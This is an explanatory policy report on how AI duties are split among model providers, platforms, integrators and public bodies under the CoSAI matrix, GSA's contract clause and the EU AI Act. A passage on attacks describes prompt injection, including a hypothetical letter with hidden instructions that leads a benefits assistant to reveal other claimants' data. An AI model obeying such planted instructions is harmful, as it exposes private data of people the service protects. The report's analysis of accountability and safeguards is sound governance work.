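Under the CoSAI matrix, as in cloud computing, a customer's duties depend on the level of service. The benefits assistant's integrator uses a managed platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which hosts models for customers to build on. Such a platform falls between a finished application such as ChatGPT and rented servers on which customers run a model themselves.

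For a managed platform, the framework splits each layer between a customer and a vendor. The benefits assistant has two parties on each side, so the table below divides the duties further:

| Layer | City | Integrator | Platform | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Sets rules for use, trains staff, complies with benefits law | – | Monitors platform usage, supplies administrative tools | – |
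| Information | Decides which claims data the assistant may use | Applies privacy controls | Encrypts data, supplies identity systems | – |
| Application | "Responsible" for safety systems | Designs and secures the assistant, accountable for its safety systems | Supplies development tools | – |
| Platform | – | Chooses a model, decides whether to fine-tune it | Hosts the model, supplies basic guardrails | – |
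| Model provider | Evaluates the model? | Evaluates the model? | – | Trains and documents the model |

The question marks are there because CoSAI assigns model evaluation to "the customer". The integrator is the platform's customer and the city is the integrator's, so each could reasonably expect the other to evaluate the model.

The integrator and the city would also put the assistant in different categories, because the integrator is building on a managed platform while the city is buying a finished application. The category affects who is accountable for the rulebook passages that the integrator's software attaches to each question. CoSAI lists accountability for such retrieved documents as "Shared" on a managed platform, but assigns it to the application's developer in a finished product. If the assistant quoted last year's income limit, the integrator could cite the managed-platform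 column and the city could cite the finished-application column. CoSAI suggests that organisations may need to define the operating model for each component, which would help here if the city and the integrator agreed on it before launch.

### Attacks, evidence and autonomy

The framework is at its best when dealing with an attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, so that it disobeys its own. CoSAI gives the example of an attack that gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. It divides accountability as follows:

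- The provider answers for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform answers for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits the damage.
- The application developer answers for checking inputs and restricting the data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access and keeping incident procedures.

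This works because each party has its own safeguard, which an investigator can check separately. Suppose a claimant uploaded a letter with hidden instructions and the assistant revealed other people's claims. The integrator would have to explain why the assistant could read those claims, and the city would have to say whether it had allowed that access. But the method wouldn't help much when instructions from different parties are harmless separately but cause harm together, because each party's safeguards could have worked as designed.

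CoSAI also wants "verifiable evidence" for every assignment. A model provider should supply at least a model card (a document describing the model's intended use and test results), information about its training data, bias evaluations and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A platform should supply an outside audit of its security controls, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on incident response. Evidence for the application includes its safety tests. A city could copy much of this list into a tender, and suppliers would have to explain any missing documents.

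The platform's audit is better evidence than the model card because it comes from an outside party, while the model card is largely the provider's description of its own product. None of the provider's documents would show whether the assistant applies this city's rules correctly.

The evidence required increases with an agent's autonomy, which CoSAI grades from L0 to L5. An L0 system only provides information, while an L5 agent makes decisions across several domains, and people review those decisions only afterwards. At L0 and L1, ordinary logs and a record of which tools the system may use are enough. At L2 and L3, the organisation must test every quarter whether people can override the agent. At L4 and L5, it must test the off switch monthly or after each deployment. This seems a sensible use of limited staff, since a city whose assistant only answers questions can skip most of the testing.

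CoSAI promises faster responses from vendors and less finger-pointing, but it gives no data to support these claims and describes no organisation that has tried the framework.

### Where the framework breaks its own rule

CoSAI's tables of individual components have 17 rows, each with exactly one accountable party. The summary table of operating models is less consistent, with 11 of its 20 customer cells reading "Shared". This doesn't necessarily contradict the rule of one accountable party per component, because CoSAI, much like Amazon, defines "Shared" as complementary obligations. A shared layer can contain several components, each with one accountable party.

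Seven other customer cells are harder to defend because they contradict the vendor's cell for the same layer. They are marked "Customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer and no default controls from the vendor. The vendor's cell is marked "Provider-managed", which means that the vendor owns and operates the layer. All 20 vendor cells are marked this way, even for applications that customers build themselves on rented servers. The more detailed lists in the appendix make better sense, so this may just be careless drafting, but a busy official will probably look at the summary first.

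CoSAI deliberately departs from the rule for highly autonomous agents. At L0 and L1, the user or organisation has primary accountability for what the agent does. At L2 and L3, accountability moves to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the developer and the supplier of the agent software have "shared accountability".

That may be realistic, since neither company fully controls such an agent. But it leaves the customer with two accountable parties for the systems that people supervise least. CoSAI advises customers to get accountability clauses in their contracts with the agent software supplier at L5, and a customer would probably want them at L4 too.

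The sliding scale also suits companies better than public bodies. The city is primarily accountable as long as the benefits assistant only answers questions. If the assistant sorted claims on its own while staff watched, accountability for its behaviour would move to the integrator. But delegating more to software doesn't reduce what a city owes its residents. CoSAI does keep the organisation accountable for setting an agent's limits and for the policy on overriding it, and a city would be wise to interpret those responsibilities broadly.

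### Model updates, incidents and consequences

None of the 17 rows covers retesting an application after the model changes. The omission is surprising because CoSAI uses this problem to argue for the framework. It warns that without clear assignments, healthcare organisations cannot determine who validates model changes. CoSAI adds in its announcement that a hospital must be able to show auditors what process it followed after a model update.

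The CoSAI matrix does not require anyone to rerun the city's tests when the provider releases a new version of its model. The closest duty is the provider's duty to publish version information and document its changes. Even a perfectly documented update could therefore introduce errors that reach residents.

No row covers incident reporting either, though CoSAI mentions parts of it in its descriptions of the parties. Platforms should notify customers of platform incidents, users should report anomalies, and the organisation's governance staff should ensure that response plans exist. The provider should disclose vulnerabilities, but CoSAI doesn't list a duty to tell customers about harmful answers. CoSAI sets no reporting deadlines like FedRAMP's.

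The section on incident response consists of a sample prompt. CoSAI suggests giving the framework to an AI system, describing a prompt injection attack and asking who is responsible for detection, containment, eradication and lessons learned. The AI could probably produce a decent first draft of these assignments, but the vendors would not have agreed to them.

CoSAI's implementation plan gives organisations one month for assessment and then three months to put the framework in place, including writing incident playbooks and testing coordination with vendors. They are also supposed to add responsibility matrices to their vendor contracts in the first of those three months, which a city on a provider's standard terms would struggle to do.

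In its framework, the Coalition for Secure AI leaves the consequences of failure to law, contracts and internal policy, and advises organisations to agree remedies with their vendors at each boundary between layers. This is reasonable for a voluntary document, but it means that an "accountable" party may not have to do anything for the people harmed. The city's contract with the integrator covers only one boundary, so the provider could be accountable for content filtering in CoSAI's table without owing the city anything.

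Wrong advice may fall outside the framework. A statement at the end of the document limits CoSAI's work to security and excludes safety, bias detection, misinformation and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Yet one of the document's examples is Air Canada, which had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The benefits assistant could easily make the same kind of mistake.

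### Other published matrices

Microsoft divides duties between itself and its customer across three layers. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft is operationally responsible for the whole application, including the model and the safety systems. On its Azure AI platform, it shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning and integration. The scheme is easier to follow than CoSAI's, but it has no separate category for an outside model provider, even though Azure offers OpenAI's models.

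Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products to minimise the expertise they need. This is good advice for a small city, though it also favours Microsoft's own product, Copilot. Microsoft now has a separate responsibility model for agents. Amazon had not published a responsibility model for AI when CoSAI released its framework.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, has a much more detailed matrix. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) reports that the current version has 247 controls and 320 assessment questions. The alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, application provider, AI customer and "orchestrated service provider", which supplies the platform that connects and governs models. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that some controls have one owner and others are shared.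 Every control has a code, as in FedRAMP's catalogue, so a city could compare two vendors' answers on the same point.

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix partly fills the gaps in CoSAI's. Control SEF-04 covers testing the response to AI incidents, and A&A-03 calls for independent assessments after significant changes. The Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* also sets a minimum of one assessment a year.

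But a provider might not consider a new model version a significant change. The assessments also cover each party's own controls, so a provider could pass without anyone testing the city's pre-screen. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, customers should review the provider's audit report for gaps that affect their use and raise any concerns, so the city needs someone who can spot those gaps.

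Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) offers principles but no table of duties. It recommends allocating responsibility early in development, according to how much control each party has, and uses cloud computing as a precedent. Unlike CoSAI, it also discusses indemnities and no-fault insurance for harms that the allocation doesn't cover.

US states may get their own guidance from GovRAMP, a non-profit that runs a programme similar to FedRAMP for state and local governments. GovRAMP says it will clarify how providers and governments divide AI duties, and its *AI Security Task Force* planned to draft guidance on shared responsibility in the second quarter of 2026. For now, governments can use two narrower GovRAMP documents. The *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026), published in July, is a form on which vendors disclose how their AI works, what data it uses and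 its limitations. *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), published in August, lists questions about matters such as data handling and who is responsible for what.

GovRAMP describes the questions as neither a checklist nor a guarantee of security, but they would still be useful to a city that doesn't know its software contains AI. Vendors often add AI through routine updates. GovRAMP now flags AI on its lists of approved products. It also planned to treat generative AI as a significant change that vendors must report.

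### The experts' view

In CoSAI's component tables, the customer (the user or organisation) is accountable in 7 of the 17 rows, more than any other party, while the model provider is accountable in 4. These counts don't measure how important each row is, but other writers also place much of the responsibility on the customer. ShanShan Pa, writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compares the model provider to a car manufacturer and the customer to the driver, who is responsible for any accident they cause.

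A panel of AI risk experts put more of the responsibility on developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

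The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 on most. Deployers and infrastructure companies had moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. The experts ranked false or misleading information among the five most severe risks, but CoSAI excludes misinformation and hallucinations from its scope.

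A safeguard in the model can protect every customer at once, as with safer defaults at Amazon. Saeri and colleagues add that for risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, deployers would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harm. This argument is convincing for dangers that come from the model itself, but less so for mistakes about one city's benefit rules.

The ratings also combine three questions that a responsibility matrix needs to keep separate: who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose actions contribute to it. A high score for developers could reflect any of these. The experts agreed most about who had primary responsibility and less about who was moderately responsible, so the study is a weaker guide to dividing the remaining work among platforms, integrators and deployers. Saeri and colleagues think the disagreement about responsibility is largely about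 values and that more data would not settle it.

The panel was not a representative sample. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and 79 per cent of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Only 12 said they worked in government and 9 at a frontier AI company, so the panel included few people from the organisations that would have to carry out these duties. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

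To guard against the problem of many hands, they would keep primary responsibility with model developers and governance bodies, and have everyone else add to their protections without replacing them. For the benefits assistant, the city's tests would add to the provider's, and the provider could not refuse to fix a fault in its model on the grounds that the city had agreed to check the answers.

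## The US government's contract clause for language models

CoSAI's framework is voluntary, so a city that wanted to use it would have to persuade its suppliers to agree. The US government has much more bargaining power, and in 2026 it put its own division of AI duties into a standard contract clause. GSA wrote the clause, 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation (GSAR), for government purchases of large language models. Many federal agencies buy through GSA's ready-made contracts, so the clause can apply to a large part of the market.

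GSA published drafts in March and June, and the final text took effect on 19 October. The three versions differ most in how they apply to the main contractor's suppliers. Contract terms usually apply to suppliers through flow-down, which requires the main contractor to impose a term on them.

### March: one contractor answers for every supplier

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) made the company that signed the contract responsible for all compliance with the clause. This included compliance by any other firm that "directly or indirectly" provided, operated or licensed the AI system, whether or not that firm was a subcontractor. For the benefits assistant, the integrator would have been responsible for compliance by both the platform and the provider.

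This follows the RACI rule of one accountable party, which suits the buyer because it has only one company to call. But that company may have little power over the others. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a company with 200 staff that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would in effect be certifying that its AI supplier complied with every provision of the clause.

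Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the March draft also took precedence over commercial terms, including terms of service the government had already accepted. This protected the government from a provider's non-negotiable terms but did not change the contract between the provider and the integrator. An integrator could therefore owe the government 30 days' notice of a planned change even if the provider owed the integrator none.

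### June: four roles, each with its own clause

GSA published the second draft on 17 June and asked for comments before deciding how to proceed, according to GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). This version replaced the catch-all "service provider" with four roles based on NIST's guidance on AI risk. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out the definitions:

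- The developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model.
- The system operator hosts and runs it.
- The system integrator selects the model and adapts it to a particular use, including through standing instructions, reference documents and guardrails.
- The service provider delivers the finished application to government users.

The first three roles are the provider, platform and integrator of the benefits assistant. The firm that built the assistant would also have been the service provider, since it delivers the finished product. Each role had a separate flow-down clause, and a company with two roles had to accept both clauses.

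The June draft was close to a responsibility matrix with legal force. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that its ban on embedding partisan judgements applied to system prompts and retrieved documents as well as to training. Integrators often control the prompts and documents, so they would have had to answer for their own choices, which a clause about models alone would not cover.

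The main contractor had to work out which roles its suppliers filled and show that those suppliers complied. It could do this by putting the right terms in their contracts or by collecting attestations, their statements that they had met the requirements. It also had 72 hours to report any known breach by anyone in the supply chain to the contracting officer, who manages the contract.

GSA seems to have been unsure whether this would work. It asked commenters whether it had defined the roles clearly and whether they understood how to implement the flow-down clauses.

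### Why GSA dropped the roles

GSA received more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that many of the objections were that the draft put duties on the wrong party, though the companies disagreed about which party that was.

Palantir, whose platform lets customers use other companies' models, objected to answering for models it does not control. It called the idea that it could do so "fundamentally flawed and irrational" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected on behalf of companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Such a publisher may never receive government data or contract with the government, so it could not accept a flow-down clause. Nvidia argued that the rule would therefore exclude open models from federal contracts.

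Contractors' associations made similar points. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties for open-weight developers unworkable. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a significant share of the sales under GSA contracts, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can answer only for matters within their control. They cannot, for example, stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content or make the provider disclose a model's intermediate steps. BSA, a software trade association, wanted to exempt most companies that deliver finished applications because they probably could not comply.

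Each objection is reasonable on its own. But if a platform isn't responsible for a model because another company made it, and the maker isn't responsible because it never sees the customer, then nobody is responsible for an open model running on a contractor's platform. Palantir's argument is weaker. Palantir cannot retrain another company's model, but it can choose which models to offer, test them and withdraw a bad one. Nvidia cannot warn an agency if it doesn't know the agency is using its model.

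GSA publicly gave only general reasons for the final changes. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency wanted to reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify contractors' duties and make the clause more commercially workable. The final flow-down terms are very close to what Nvidia had asked for, which was that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

### October: flow-down follows the data

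The final clause does not define the four roles. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a subcontractor is now any firm that supplies something in connection with the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data. The main contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data, and it remains responsible for implementing the clause.

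For privacy, this is a better rule than the June version. Any company that receives claimants' details should have to protect them. A contractor can identify these companies by tracing where the data goes, without having to decide whether a firm that hosts and adjusts a model is an operator, an integrator or both.

The new rule also makes it easier to use open models, especially "fully open" ones, whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the model. GSA does not require contractors to flow down the restrictions on foreign control for fully open models, but this exemption does not cover models with only open weights. Open models can help with evaluation, because an agency that runs a downloaded model on its own servers decides when to replace it. The agency's test results then stay valid until it changes something.

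The clause leaves a gap in safety duties, because a company can be essential to a model's safety without seeing any government data. A cloud platform can run a provider's model on its own servers and keep customers' questions from the provider. The provider might then not count as a subcontractor, although it knows best what changed in a new version and may be the only party able to correct the model. The clause would clearly cover the platform, which handles every question but did not train the model.

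Contractors can try to fill this gap with private agreements. In December 2025 OMB told agencies what to obtain from vendors of language models. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), this includes results of tests for bias or accuracy, and any controls that a vendor has added to another company's model. The law firm advises contractors to require the same documentation in their contracts with developers. A large contractor may manage this, but the 200-person company in the Baker Botts example would probably get the provider's standard terms.

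### The duties in the final clause

The final clause applies when the government buys a product, such as a chatbot or an agent, in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, whereas the June draft exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors. It generally does not cover contractors' purely internal use of AI.

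GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its regulation for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. The table draws on Wiley's alert, Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

| Subject | Duty or right | Limit |
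|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | The contractor gives notice within seven calendar days of a material change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes answers worse or less truthful | The period starts when the contractor identifies the change |
| Breaches of the clause | The contractor tells the contracting officer within 72 hours | Only material violations count |
| Testing | The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it | The contractor owes only "best efforts" to supply the tools |
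| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time | The agency needs another way to do the work |
| Vetting suppliers | The contractor uses "best efforts" to vet and oversee subcontractors | Only firms that handle government data count as subcontractors |
| Removing a failed system | The contractor pays decommissioning costs if the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failure | At most 25% of the affected order |

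The seven-day notice depends on the contractor's own testing. If a new model version starts telling part-time workers that they cannot claim benefits, an integrator that checks conversations every week might find the fault within days, and would then have seven days to report it. If the integrator never checks, it might not identify the change, and the seven days would not begin. A version that is better overall but worse on part-time workers might look like a harmful change only to the agency.

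Wrong advice could also fall outside the 72-hour rule. That rule covers violations of the clause, which requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and to have it indicate uncertainty. A contractor that made those efforts would not violate the clause even if its assistant gave a harmful answer. The March draft had a separate 72-hour duty to report incidents, but it used the definition in federal information security law, which was written for breaches and other security failures. FedRAMP's rules have much the same gap.

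It is unclear whether requiring "best efforts" in vetting is stricter than requiring "due diligence", as the June draft did. The test is how hard the contractor tried, so a contractor that vetted a supplier carefully and was deceived has probably complied. Contractors may show compliance through flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of their vetting. An attestation is much the same kind of evidence as GSA's assurance to Login.gov's customers that the service met an identity standard.

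The right to test is the most useful part of the clause for safety because the tests cover the system "as deployed and configured". An agency can therefore check the model, standing instructions, documents and filters together, and find faults that arise only from their combination. Zava likewise warns private buyers that a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the real service behaves.

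Suppliers were less happy about the tests because the drafts let the government keep them secret. BSA wanted GSA to use widely available methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Secrecy is useful because a supplier that knows the questions can adjust its product to pass them. But ending a contract over a test result that the supplier could not examine would be unfair. The June draft offered a sensible compromise by requiring the government to explain the basis for its decision without disclosing the test. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, also asked for a defined period to correct problems before any termination.

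Another objection concerns the government's plan to test for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as bias, truthfulness and safety. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that she did not know exactly what this phrase means and that people could read it very differently. An agency could use its testing rights to check advice on housing benefit or to put political pressure on a supplier. GSA did remove most of the earlier wording about "unbiased AI principles", and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought this left less room for political misuse.

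The June draft allowed the government to suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The final clause drops that condition, so an agency can suspend a model when staff suspect a problem but cannot yet prove it. An agency that believes it has no fallback, as Queensland Health did, will still find it hard to use this right.

GSA had left the cap on decommissioning costs blank in June. With a cap of 25% of the order's value, a contractor with a $4 million order would pay at most $1 million towards removing a failed system. That money would go to the government and would not compensate a claimant who had lost months of rent support because the system gave a wrong answer.

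### Notice before a model changes

The March draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before materially changing the AI systems they had disclosed or adding a new supplier. The June draft extended this to any planned material change affecting the service. It also required 30 days' notice before a contractor discontinued or replaced a model, and immediate notice of emergency changes.

The final clause still covers access to successor models. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the government try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. Zava rightly warns that this wording does not guarantee access.

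The broader 30-day notice is less certain. Neither Zava nor Will mentions it among the final duties, so an agency should check its own contract before relying on it. The trial period partly makes up for this, because an agency can't try a replacement for 30 days without knowing about it. But a provider can alter a model without replacing it or changing its name. For such a change, the seven-day notice would come after the contractor had identified the harm, and possibly after residents had received wrong answers.

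An exception also applies when an outside provider decides to retire the model. The contractor must then pass on the provider's notice within five business days and use best efforts to arrange access to the successor once it is available. This exception would normally apply to a service like the benefits assistant, because its integrator has no model of its own.

In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November, giving them 61 days' notice. If a contractor had taken all five business days to pass this on, the agency would have had about 54 days left. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the agency already has test cases and someone to run them. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tool on 30 November too, so an agency that relied on it would have had to move its tests during the same period.

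### Who sets a model's limits

The March draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies", although it did not require anyone to retrain the model to comply. Letson and colleagues list this term among those that GSA kept in June. Such a ban would move a safety duty from the provider to the agency, which would have to decide which lawful requests were unwise. The government's concern is also fair, because a supplier's general policy could block legitimate work such as investigating benefit fraud.

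A dispute between Anthropic and the government had made this question urgent. Anthropic was willing to supply its Claude models to the military, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The Defense Department insisted on use for "all lawful purposes", arguing that the law, not a supplier, should limit military operations. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA released its March draft after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls a "very public breakup". Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington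 declined to suspend a related decision labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled who may set the limits. A responsibility matrix could not have settled this either, because both sides knew who had built the restrictions but disagreed about who had the right to impose them.

### What agencies must do themselves

The clause gives agencies rights against their suppliers, but an agency's own duties are set out in OMB memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, which has special rules for "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. If a federal agency ran the benefits assistant and its caseworkers relied heavily on the pre-screen's results, the pre-screen would probably qualify. A chatbot that only explained the rules might not,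 even though a wrong explanation could stop someone from claiming benefits.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects how it will work in practice. It must also write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, expected benefits, data quality and possible harms. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for poor performance and harmful effects. The agency must also provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

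A supplier's secrecy about its model does not exempt an agency from testing it. Under the memo, the agency can send questions to the service and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results. The first method gives better evidence because the agency sees the answers itself. GSA's clause supports this method by giving the agency a right to test the live system.

The clause and the memo also fit together well on impact assessments. The agency has to write the assessment, and the March draft required the contractor to provide the necessary information on request. In June, GSA added that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. This exemption seems acceptable for most purposes, since an agency can measure how often the assistant misjudges past claims without seeing that material. It is a bigger problem if the agency wants to know why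 the errors occur.

The companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor the AI they buy, to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid depending on one vendor. It also favours American AI. GSA turned much of this into standard contract wording. Its March draft banned training on government data, took its definition of American AI from the memo, and required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats. The export rule helps with safety as well as price, because an agency that can move its documents and conversation records to another supplier can more easily suspend a faulty model.

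Neither memo binds a city, but the clause might still be useful to one. The March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, which for information technology includes state and local governments. A city that buys elsewhere could copy the terms, as Zava recommends to private companies, though it would have to negotiate them without GSA's bargaining power. The trial of a successor model and the right to test the live service are probably the terms most worth insisting on. The city could then run claims it has already decided through the old and new models and compare the errors before any resident used the new one.

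## Duties set by statute: the EU AI Act

GSA's clause binds only companies that sell to the government or handle its data under a contract. A statute can also bind a model provider that has never dealt with the public body using its model. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does this by giving companies and public bodies in the AI supply chain separate duties to document, test, monitor and report. But most of the duties that matter for a benefits service will not apply until December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments signed in July, postponed them.

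### Three roles and a city crest

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems, such as the finished applications people use. The model provider puts a model on the market. The system provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its authority for anything other than personal purposes.

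If the city with the benefits assistant were in the EU, the company that trained the model would be the model provider, the integrator would normally be the system provider and the city would be the deployer. The platform would be one of the third parties that supply services to the system provider, with no role of its own. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds companies that fine-tune models as a separate group.

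Putting the city's name on an assistant could change these roles. A city that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own name fits the definition of a system provider, even if a contractor wrote all the software. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a city also becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk product that is already on the market, although the article allows a contract to allocate the duties differently. A city would therefore be wise to settle whose name goes on the assistant before signing a contract.

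### When the assistant becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to those that are "high-risk". Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The assistant's pre-screen does this when it sorts a claim as likely eligible or likely ineligible. Explaining which documents a claimant needs doesn't count as evaluating eligibility, because the assistant isn't assessing anyone.

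The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, so the integrator might argue that the pre-screen merely prepares files for a caseworker. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) make this argument difficult. For job applications, the Commission treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even when recruiters can override it, because the ranking affects who reaches the next stage. It exempts tools that schedule interviews or confirm an applicant's professional registration. By the same reasoning, checking whether a claimant has attached a payslip would probably be exempt, but sorting the claim would not. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, also reads the draft to mean that human involvement does not affect the classification.

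The distinction is less clear in a conversation. A resident who has just lost her job and asks whether she can get help with the rent wants a judgement on her own case. If the assistant replies that she probably can't, she may give up, as she would after a bad pre-screen result. An integrator wanting to keep the assistant out of the high-risk class might therefore have to remove the pre-screen and also stop the assistant from answering such questions.

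Suppliers of general chat products may not be able to avoid the classification just by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads the draft as presuming that a broadly marketed multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has consistently excluded them in all relevant documents. A company that advertised its chatbot for public-sector decisions would find it hard to show that it had done so.

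If the assistant is not high-risk, the Act requires much less. The main duty is to make sure residents know they are talking to an AI.

### What the model provider owes

Article 53 requires the model provider to give documentation to companies that build systems on its model, known as "downstream providers". Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the formats it accepts, what downstream providers need to connect it to their systems, and the type and origin of its training data.

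That list does not include evaluation results, which the model provider must record in a separate technical file and give to regulators on request. So the integrator has a right to know how much text the model can process at once but not its test scores, though many providers publish them anyway. The city has no right to either document, because it is not building a system.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to answer integrators' requests for additional information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

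Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

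These evaluations are unlikely to cover the benefits assistant's mistakes, because the code directs signatories to four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The integrator and the city still have to test the model on the city's benefit rules.

An integrator could become a model provider by modifying the model, but this would be rare. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, it happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) uses a threshold of one third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning a model on the city's past letters would need only a tiny fraction of that, so the integrator would remain the system provider and be responsible for the tuned assistant in that role. This is better than CoSAI's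 table, which makes the model provider accountable for tuning.

### What the integrator and the city owe

The provider of a high-risk system has the longest list of duties. It must manage risks, test the system, document it and write instructions for the deployer. Under Article 72 it must also monitor the system throughout its life, using data from deployers and other sources. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template.

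The integrator can't do all this without help from its suppliers, so Article 25 requires a written agreement with each of them. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the integrator needs to comply. The 2026 amendments expressly named AI models among the supplies covered and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. This gives a small integrator an argument against a provider's standard terms, because a provider that refuses any agreement is breaking the law too.

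The exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. The EU's approach is therefore nearly the opposite of GSA's, and Nvidia's objection about open models would apply to the AI Act too.

The city's duties as a deployer are mainly in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. It has to:

- follow the integrator's instructions and monitor the system
- assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it
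- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them
- check that the system is in the EU's public database, and not use it if it isn't

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before first using it. The city would have to describe how it will use the pre-screen, who could be affected and how, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then have to report the results to a national regulator. The amendments let the city reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

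The amendments also allow a deployer, in exceptional cases and with safeguards, to use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity to look for bias. The city could use such data to check whether the pre-screen wrongly rejects disabled claimants more often than others, although the amendments don't require this check.

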